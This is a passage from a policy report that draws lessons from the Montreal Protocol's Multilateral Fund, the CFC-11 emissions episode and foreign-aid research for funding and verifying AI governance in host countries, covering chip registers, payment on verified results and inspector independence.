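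The committee holds governments to the limit but gives them some freedom over how they meet it. In one revised agreement published by UNIDO, the country may move money within each industrial sector as circumstances change, but it needs approval through the annual work plan to switch from the technology in its plan. Independent verification also covers the country's own monitoring.

A country that exceeds its limit is no longer entitled to its next instalment on schedule. The committee can restore payments once the country has caught up, and it may also deduct a fixed sum for each kilogram over the limit. The following example uses a rate of $180 per ODP kilogram, which is typical of agreements with small consumers, but the other numbers are invented. The country has a limit of 10 ODP tonnes, its next instalment is $90,000, and the agreement caps the deduction at that amount.

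| Actual consumption | Excess | Penalty before the cap | Country receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 ODP tonnes | None | $0 | $90,000 |
| 10.2 ODP tonnes | 200 ODP kg | $36,000 | $54,000 |
| 10.5 ODP tonnes | 500 ODP kg | $90,000 | $0 |
| 11.0 ODP tonnes | 1,000 ODP kg | $180,000 | $0 |

For HCFC-22, the penalty is $9.90 per actual kilogram, nearly twice the maximum of $5.10 per kilogram that the committee will now pay for HFC cuts in the servicing sector of larger countries. A government therefore cannot profit by taking money to give up a kilogram of gas and then allowing someone to import it. However, the penalty stops rising once the breach exceeds 10.5 ODP tonnes, and beyond that point only the suspension of later payments deters a larger breach.

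The committee usually holds back part of the money, often about a tenth, until the end of the agreement. The recipient therefore still has something to lose near the end, which eases the problem the United States faced once chips had been delivered. After the last payment, the fund has nothing left to withhold under that agreement. But the treaty limit still applies, and the parties can suspend some of the rights of a country that persistently violates the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals.

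The fund can also recover money from an unsuccessful project. A Jordanian factory received equipment to build large rooftop air conditioners that use propane. In December 2024 the committee invited UNIDO to propose a way for the factory to make chillers with the equipment instead, at no further cost to the fund. In May 2025 the committee told UNIDO to return the project's remaining money.

### The national ozone offices

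Grants for "institutional strengthening" help pay for a national ozone office, usually a few officials in the environment ministry. These officials collect data on imports and production, help run the licensing system, draft rules, work with customs and report to the treaty's secretariat. The grants come closer than the fund's other spending to building the governance capacity that an AI host needs.

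The grants are small and continue for as long as the government keeps renewing them. Since 2022 the minimum has been $60,000 a year, less than the $80,000 cost of one AI specialist in the earlier example of the UN fund. Ozone offices can manage on this because governments also contribute staff and UNEP provides shared help through its Compliance Assistance Programme, which had a budget of $11.2 million for 2025. Ozone officers also meet in regional networks, where new officials can ask colleagues from neighbouring countries how to fill in a form or spot a mislabelled gas cylinder.

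Long-term funding lets an office stay open after individual projects end. In 2025 the committee approved an emergency grant for an office whose building had burned down. The fund also gets better data, since the same office prepares the figures on which later payments depend. This creates a conflict of interest, because reporting excess consumption may cost the office's own government money. Independent verification reduces the risk, but each year the committee leaves some small countries unchecked.

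After the first evaluation of these grants in 2000, the committee urged governments to give ozone offices a clear mandate, access to senior decision-makers and stable staffing. Funding alone had evidently not secured these in every country. An AI office could have the same trouble if its staff lacked the authority to demand records.

Later evaluations leave important questions open. In May 2025 the committee approved plans for a study of how HCFC plans have contributed to laws and national strategies, and whether the gains last. It also approved a study of training and certification for refrigeration technicians. The fund adopted a policy that makes evaluation more independent of the staff who monitor projects. For more than three decades it had tracked amounts of chemicals, which are much easier to measure than improvements in a ministry's work.

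### Bilateral projects inside the fund

Article 10 lets a donor deliver "a percentage" of its contribution through its own projects, and the parties set the limit at 20%. These projects must relate strictly to treaty compliance, bring additional resources and meet agreed incremental costs. They go to the same Executive Committee as the agencies' projects, and the fund's treasurer then subtracts their cost from what the donor owes.

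Donors have used this option much less than they could. Bilateral projects account for $182.6 million, or 4.8%, of the $3.83 billion approved for projects before fees.

| Who delivers the projects | Approved, before fees | Fees as a share of that sum | Paid out, as a share of approvals plus fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | $1,232m | 11% | 94% |
| UNIDO | $986m | 13% | 86% |
| UNDP | $969m | 14% | 89% |
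| UNEP | $465m | 8% | 79% |
| Donor governments | $183m | 10% | 87% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because approvals run to July 2025 and payments to the end of 2023. It gives no sign that donor governments spend the money unusually fast or slowly. It also doesn't show whether their projects work better than others, and nobody appears to have published an evaluation comparing them. A fair comparison would have to account for how projects are chosen, since a donor can pick an easy country or a task its own experts know well.

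The arrangement could suit AI assistance. Japan, for instance, could train Malaysian inspectors itself and count the cost towards its share of a common fund. Japanese officials would keep a direct relationship with the Malaysian regulator, but a committee that includes recipient countries would still have to approve the work. A donor could not count the cost of promoting its own products unless the committee agreed that the promotion was necessary for compliance.

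### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 was once a common ingredient of insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to end production by 2010. Governments were reporting almost none, so scientists expected the gas's concentration in the air to keep falling steadily, even though old foam still leaks it.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and suspected new production in eastern Asia. Their evidence included a growing difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres, and readings in Hawaii that showed CFC-11 arriving with other industrial gases.

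Two investigations narrowed down the source. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues then analysed readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, using wind models to trace the gas to its source. In 2019 they concluded that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for 40–60% of the global rise. There were too few stations elsewhere to trace the rest.

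The fund's own checks did not detect the breach. China had completed its CFC agreement, for which verifiers had inspected known plants and their records. An illegal workshop would not have been on their list. The fund also had no CFC instalment left to withhold, although China was still receiving money to phase out HCFCs.

In late 2018, within months of the first paper, governments adopted a decision on the "unexpected emissions" at the Ozone Secretariat's *Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*. In it, they asked scientists for more evidence and called for a review of the treaty's checks. The committee chair's later report, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III*, discussed the emissions together with verification and enforceable licences and quotas. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen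 to roughly their earlier level, and global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–18 average.

Public exposure probably mattered more than any financial penalty. Chinese officials could dispute a campaign group's interviews much more easily than matching measurements from separate monitoring networks. China also had its own reasons to act, since the illegal producers were breaking Chinese law and undercutting companies that had switched.

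Filling the gaps in monitoring has taken much longer. In July 2026 the committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional air monitoring and brought in the World Meteorological Organization to help, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). The committee approved another $1.8 million to keep three stations running. But in November the parties failed to agree on arrangements for countries that might host new stations, or on better licensing, reporting and measures against illegal trade.

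A similar gap persists for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making HCFC-22. Scientists measure more of it in the air than governments report. Outside measurement can reveal such a problem, but governments still have to agree on how to respond. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) called how to handle such discrepancies one of the more contentious issues at that year's meeting. In 2026 the parties asked for further scientific analysis and encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily.

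### What an AI fund could copy

The easiest feature of the ozone fund to copy is the small permanent office, which would give later projects somebody to work with. A grant of $200,000 a year to each of the 92 vulnerable states in the UN's AI plan would cost $55 million over three years, about a third of the ozone fund's first three-year budget. The same grant could go to hosts such as Malaysia and Brazil, which the UN plan would not prioritize.

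An AI fund could also adopt the evenly divided committee, the cut-off date and the rule on extra costs. The extra costs of governing a data centre might include inspectors, secure record-keeping and staff who can test models, but not the building and chips, which the owner would buy anyway. A host country with rich investors could reasonably cover part of these costs through licence fees.

Payment on verified results would work best for chip security, because chips can be counted. A fund could, for example, agree to pay Malaysia in four instalments for an import register. A verifier could compare the register with exporters' shipment records, then check serial numbers at a random sample of data centres. The fund could deduct a fixed sum for every 1,000 missing chips. The United States would have to share some of its export data. Smuggled chips would appear in neither the register nor the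 shipment records, just as the illegal CFC-11 did not appear in the Chinese accounts.

Model safety has no unit like the ODP tonne. Ten careful tests may be worth more than a hundred superficial ones, so the committee would need experts to judge quality. Recipients would also have more grounds to dispute a deduction than if it were based on kilograms of gas.

The ozone fund could also offer substitutes. A refrigerator maker could change its refrigerant and sell much the same refrigerator, and once it had scrapped the old equipment, switching back cost money. A data-centre operator has no comparable one-time conversion, because it has to screen customers and report incidents for as long as the site runs, and it can stop at any time. Continuing grants like those for ozone offices would therefore suit AI better than payments that end after four years.

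A country that stays outside the Montreal Protocol loses access to trade in the chemicals it controls. An AI fund without a treaty would lack that leverage. A group of chip suppliers could provide some of it by exporting only to hosts that pass the fund's checks, much as Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would require a certified regulator.

However, no treaty could supply for AI the kind of outside measurement that exposed China's CFC-11 emissions. Scientists in Hawaii and South Korea could detect the gas without China's permission because it spread through the atmosphere. Satellites can also detect a large data centre without the host country's permission, but an untested model running inside it releases nothing that a foreign station can measure.

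## What studies of foreign aid found about the two channels

The nuclear and ozone programmes combined money, inspection and law differently, so comparing them cannot show whether bilateral or multilateral help generally works better. Economists and political scientists have tried to answer that question with statistics on foreign aid, some covering thousands of projects. None of their studies concerns AI, and several of the countries with large data centres are too rich to need aid. The research is still useful because it tests some of the same mechanisms, such as a donor's threat to withdraw its help.

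### Does one channel work better?

*Relative Effectiveness of Bilateral and Multilateral Aid on Development Outcomes* (Biscaye, Reynolds and Anderson, 2016) reviewed 45 studies that compared the two kinds of aid and found no consistent evidence that either works better.

| What the studies measured | Bilateral better | Multilateral better | Mixed results | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
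| Economic growth | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Governance | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Government spending on development | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Health, education and poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Investment flows | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All studies | 9 | 13 | 10 | 13 |

The governance row is the most relevant to an AI regulator, and its results slightly favour multilateral aid. But it contains only seven studies, and they used measures such as corruption scores and democracy indexes, which can improve without a country becoming better able to inspect data centres.

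Researchers also tended to find what they expected. Of the 17 studies whose authors expected multilateral aid to do better, eight found that it did and only one found the opposite. Small differences in method can produce such a pattern. Ram, using data on 56 developing countries from 1970 to 1993, found that bilateral aid raised growth and multilateral aid reduced it. Headey started from the same data but added later years, left out humanitarian aid and allowed time for aid to take effect. With these changes, both kinds of aid raised growth, and multilateral aid had about twice the effect of bilateral aid.

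Biscaye and colleagues counted earmarked money as bilateral, although an international body spends it. Reinsberg separated earmarked aid from bilateral aid in *Does bilateral aid work better through multilateral channels?* (2025), using data on 1,753 regions in 160 countries from 1990 to 2022 and projects paid for by 19 donor governments. "Strictly" earmarked projects were limited to one specific intervention, while "softly" earmarked ones only had to serve a broad theme. The table gives estimates from a model that compares regions within the same country and decade, two years after the aid.

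| Outcome in the region | With a bilateral project | With a softly earmarked project | With a strictly earmarked project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household wealth, on a 100-point index | 0.26 points higher | 0.38 points lower | No clear difference |
| Deaths of children under five, per 1,000 births | No clear difference | No clear difference | 1.8 fewer |
| Freedom from corruption, on a 100-point index | No clear difference | 0.19 points higher (weak evidence) | No clear difference |

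These effects are tiny, and few of them held up in every model Reinsberg tried. The negative figures for wealth may also arise because donors chose regions that were already in trouble. A model meant to correct for such choices found larger effects on corruption. Bilateral projects worsened the corruption score by about a fifth of its standard deviation, and earmarked projects improved it by a similar amount.

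Reinsberg's explanation is that a donor government often has foreign policy reasons to keep paying a corrupt partner, so it cannot convincingly insist on reform, while an international body with some freedom over the money can. This is a plausible argument for giving an international body the job of strengthening an AI regulator, even if a supplier government handles chip security itself. But the evidence is thin, and the study leaves out projects with no specific location, including some institutional reforms. Help for a national AI office could easily be the kind of project it excludes.

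A survey experiment in Uganda found few meaningful differences between attitudes to bilateral and multilateral aid among more than 3,000 citizens and over 300 members of parliament. This is evidence against another common argument for multilateral aid, that recipients trust it more. A host government may still care a great deal about who inspects a commercially sensitive data centre, because that is more intrusive than an ordinary aid project, but UN involvement won't necessarily persuade it to grant access.

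### Threats that donors do not carry out

A host has less reason to keep a promise if it expects the provider to overlook a breach. *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Dunning 2004) reanalysed data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997 and found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only after the Cold War ended. Until then, Western governments needed allies against the Soviet Union, so African rulers had little reason to believe a threat to cut their aid.

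*Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) extended the period to 1973–2010. On average, aid made democratic change less likely only during the Cold War. Afterward, undemocratic governments of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change. Comparing the two periods cannot isolate the effect of credible threats, because much else changed around 1990. Many governments lost Soviet support, for example. This problem weakens the finding about strategically important countries less, and that finding applies fairly well to a host like the Emirates.

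Recipients can also punish donors. *Foreign Aid Withdrawals and Suspensions* (Cheeseman, Swedlund and O'Brien-Udry, 2024), which introduces a set of studies on the subject, concludes that recipients' creative ways of disciplining donors make conditions very hard to enforce. A poor government might expel a donor's staff or refuse to cooperate on migration, while a rich AI host could delay an investment or buy its next aircraft elsewhere.

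Wealth should make such a host harder to influence. Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg (2024), in *Aid effectiveness and donor motives*, note that donors may find it easier to influence poorer countries than richer ones. They survey the literature and find that aid has at best a moderate effect on economic development but can buy political concessions, which donors often want more than development. If chip deals work the same way, a provider will tend to get whatever it presses for hardest, which may be investment rather than security.

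#### Are chips more like aid or trade?

*Carrots as Sticks* (Mertens, 2024) cites earlier research that found economic pressure changes the target's behaviour about 38% of the time. Mertens argues that suspending aid works better than economic sanctions, partly because a suspension saves the donor money, whereas sanctions cost the country that imposes them. A suspension also directly reduces the target government's budget, and market forces undermine it less than they undermine sanctions.

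By these tests, withholding chips is closer to a sanction. It costs American companies sales and gives smugglers a strong incentive to evade it. It usually hurts private data-centre operators before finance ministries, though this matters less in the Gulf, where G42 and Humain are very close to their governments. American threats to Malaysia may therefore work less well than the record of aid suspensions suggests. But no other supplier yet offers a full substitute for Nvidia's best chips, whereas a government that loses aid can use another donor's money just as easily.

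*Using the Carrot as the Stick* found that American sanctions threats are more likely to succeed against countries that receive more American aid. This supports the case for spreading chip deliveries over many years. But a suspension loses force as the target government adjusts. An article on the development site Devpolicy describes how governments find other donors, or take property from political opponents to compensate their own supporters. A provider would therefore do better to act soon after a breach than to start with a long series of warnings.

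#### Withdrawal for unrelated reasons

A provider can also be too ready to withdraw. When the United States shut down its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, the decision was "driven entirely by U.S. domestic politics", in the words of Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026), and had nothing to do with the recipients' conduct. A government that may lose the benefit anyway has less reason to earn it. The earlier inequality can include this risk:

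*d* × *w* × *B* × (1 − *u*) > *G*

Here *u* is the chance that the provider ends the benefit for reasons unrelated to the host's behaviour. In the invented example, a host still waiting for all its chips would gain $1.2 billion by cheating but had an expected loss of $2 billion. If *u* is 40%, the expected loss falls to $1.2 billion, equal to the gain, and the host no longer has a clear reason to keep its promise. A provider that wants compliance therefore has to be predictable as well as strict.

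Suddenly withdrawing aid can also do great harm. The University of Chicago Harris School's *Sudden USAID Cuts Fueled Rising Conflict Across Africa, New Study Finds* reports that conflict rose immediately in regions that had depended more on USAID, although their conflict trends had not differed from those of less dependent regions in the previous 11 months. A donor that foresees such consequences may reasonably hesitate to punish a poor country. Suspending a shipment of chips to Abu Dhabi would do far less harm to ordinary people, so this reason for leniency hardly applies to rich hosts.

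### Political favours in multilateral bodies

Politics can still influence aid when an international body decides who receives it. The best evidence comes from the UN Security Council, where ten of the 15 seats rotate among countries elected for two-year terms. When a country joins, its vote becomes valuable to powerful governments, while its poverty and need for aid stay much the same. If its aid rises when it joins and falls when it leaves, politics is the most likely reason.

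Kuziemko and Werker found this pattern in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006). When a country joined the UN Security Council, its aid from the United States rose by 59% and its aid from the UN by 8%. The increase in UN aid seems to have come mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, where the United States has long had great influence. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found that council members also received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans, and that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attached about 30% fewer conditions to their loans.

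In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), Stone found that the IMF also enforced its conditions less strictly against countries with influential Western patrons. According to O'Brien-Udry's summary of the wider research, allies of the main funders tend to get more money from international lenders and face lighter requirements.

These favours do not always produce worse projects. *The Costs of Favoritism*, by Dreher, Klasen and colleagues, used the World Bank's own ratings and found that projects approved for Security Council members were no more likely than others to be rated poorly, except where the country already had heavy short-term debts. Reinsberg also notes that political interference in multilateral aid is uncommon. The difference between 59% and 8% suggests that multilateral bodies reduce a powerful government's influence without eliminating it.

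For AI hosts, lenient inspection is a greater danger than extra money. Under a certification scheme like Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, the United States would have an interest in whether the Emirates or Saudi Arabia passed, and more influence over the certifying body than almost any other member. Publishing the inspectors' findings before the board votes would help, because the board could then overrule its own experts only in public. A voting rule like the ozone fund's, which requires majorities among both donors and recipients, would also help.

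### The cost of earmarking

Earmarked funding rose from 32% of the main Western donors' aid through multilateral bodies in 2013 to 49% in 2022, according to *The Effectiveness of Core and Earmarked Funding in Multilateral Development Cooperation* (Ihl, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The rest is core funding, which each body can spend as it sees fit within its mandate.

Earmarking gives donors more control but creates extra paperwork. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) compared earmarked with core-funded projects in a sample of 7,571 from the World Bank and four other institutions. At the World Bank, earmarked projects cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise, and evaluators rated the Bank's own work on them 0.06 points lower on a six-point scale.

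That is a very small drop in quality, and the researchers did not find the same effect on ratings of what the projects achieved. When they analysed the five institutions separately, the difference in performance was statistically clear at only two. The finding on costs is therefore stronger than the one on quality, and it makes sense because each donor can demand its own reports and evaluations.

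Ihl and colleagues reviewed 36 publications and concluded that core funding generally has more advantages than earmarked funding. One of the studies they cite found that core-funded World Bank projects raised local economic activity by 3%, compared with 1.6% for projects paid for by trust funds, a common form of earmarking. Another found that, among 15 UN agencies, those that relied more on earmarked money had a smaller share of staff on permanent contracts. Having fewer permanent staff would be a serious weakness in an AI inspectorate, because an inspector who has visited the same operator for five years will notice changes that a consultant on a six-month contract would miss.

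The World Bank's evaluators found in 2011 that trust funds worked best when they served a single country. Funds with one donor and several recipient countries were the least effective, and the American-sponsored AI fund at the Bank would have this form if no other donor joined it. The evaluators also found that trust funds were better at building a country's abilities when this was a central aim and the country carried out the work. An AI fund could apply this by paying a ministry to hire and train its own inspectors instead of sending foreign ones.

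Looser conditions seem to reduce the problems. *The BMZ's Multilateral Engagement* (Heucher, Ihl and Reinstädtler, 2025), an evaluation for Germany's development ministry, recommended stable core funding and looser earmarking. A donor could give money for AI regulators in Southeast Asia and let the international body choose the countries and tasks.

Most of this research concerns poor countries, whereas a rich host can pay for its own regulator and could also become a donor. If Abu Dhabi paid a UN body to examine data centres in the Emirates, the inspectors' future funding would depend on the government they were checking. Funding from a common budget would make them more independent.

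### Reform on paper

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) describes how a government can satisfy donors without changing much. Donors can easily see whether a country has a new law, agency or strategy, but find it hard to see whether officials use it, so they reward the country for having one. The government learns that it can keep receiving money by copying the institutions of better-run countries, and managers who try to improve the actual work gain little. The book calls this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that have evolved to look like venomous ones.

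Andrews compared assessments of public finances in 31 African countries and found that their laws and procedures were better than their practice. Governments were also better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out. Budget reforms had gone further where a few finance ministry officials could make them than where many people across the country had to change how they worked. Enforcing AI rules mostly requires the second, harder kind of reform, because it depends on customs officers, electricity companies, inspectors and data-centre staff.

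Malaysia's chip permit rule, which had no import register to support it, looks like a case of mimicry. Mimicry can be unintentional, because officials may intend to enforce a law and then find that they lack the records and staff to do so.

Giving a weak agency too much to do can make matters worse, a mistake the authors call premature load bearing. A new AI office that has to license every data centre, test models and trace chips in its first year will probably do all three badly, and its staff may learn to approve forms without reading them. The authors recommend starting with a problem that local officials want to solve, trying a solution on a small scale and adjusting it in light of the results. Malaysian customs could begin with the chips entering one port, compare the declarations with what inspectors find at five data centres, and extend the register once the two match.

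This explanation fits some hosts much better than others. By the authors' measure, only eight of 102 historically developing countries had built highly capable states by 2012, and the Emirates was one of them. If the Emirati government fails to carry out a safeguard, the reason is probably not a lack of administrative skill. More training would do little good, and the provider would have to look at the government's incentives instead.

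### When field staff need freedom to judge

Donors often respond to poor implementation by setting stricter targets. Honig tested this approach in *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), using ratings of more than 14,000 projects from nine aid organisations. Projects did worse in unpredictable places, but the decline was smaller for organisations that gave field staff more freedom. Freedom also helped more with tasks whose results are hard to measure, such as improving how a ministry works. Tight control suited tasks like building a road, where managers at headquarters can judge progress from a few figures.

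AI governance includes both kinds of task. Counting chips is more like building a road, while testing models and judging incident reports are more like reforming a ministry. Inspectors with a quota of ten model tests a month would have a reason to choose quick, familiar tests, and might put off investigating a strange result that needed three weeks of work. This problem comes from the nature of the task, so it should apply in Abu Dhabi as much as in a poor country.

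Giving inspectors more freedom makes them harder to check, because an official who chooses which data centres to visit can avoid a powerful one. Donors can limit this risk without going back to quotas by having inspectors write down their reasons and asking experienced colleagues from another country to repeat a sample of the inspections. Close contact also has benefits. *Did aid promote democracy* (2015) argues that technical assistance brings more donor oversight than other aid, which left African rulers with less money to reward supporters and forced them to concede political rights. Foreign experts would not have this hold over Gulf rulers, who do not depend on aid to stay in power. But an adviser who works beside a host's inspectors every day would still be well placed to notice that nobody has visited a particular site.
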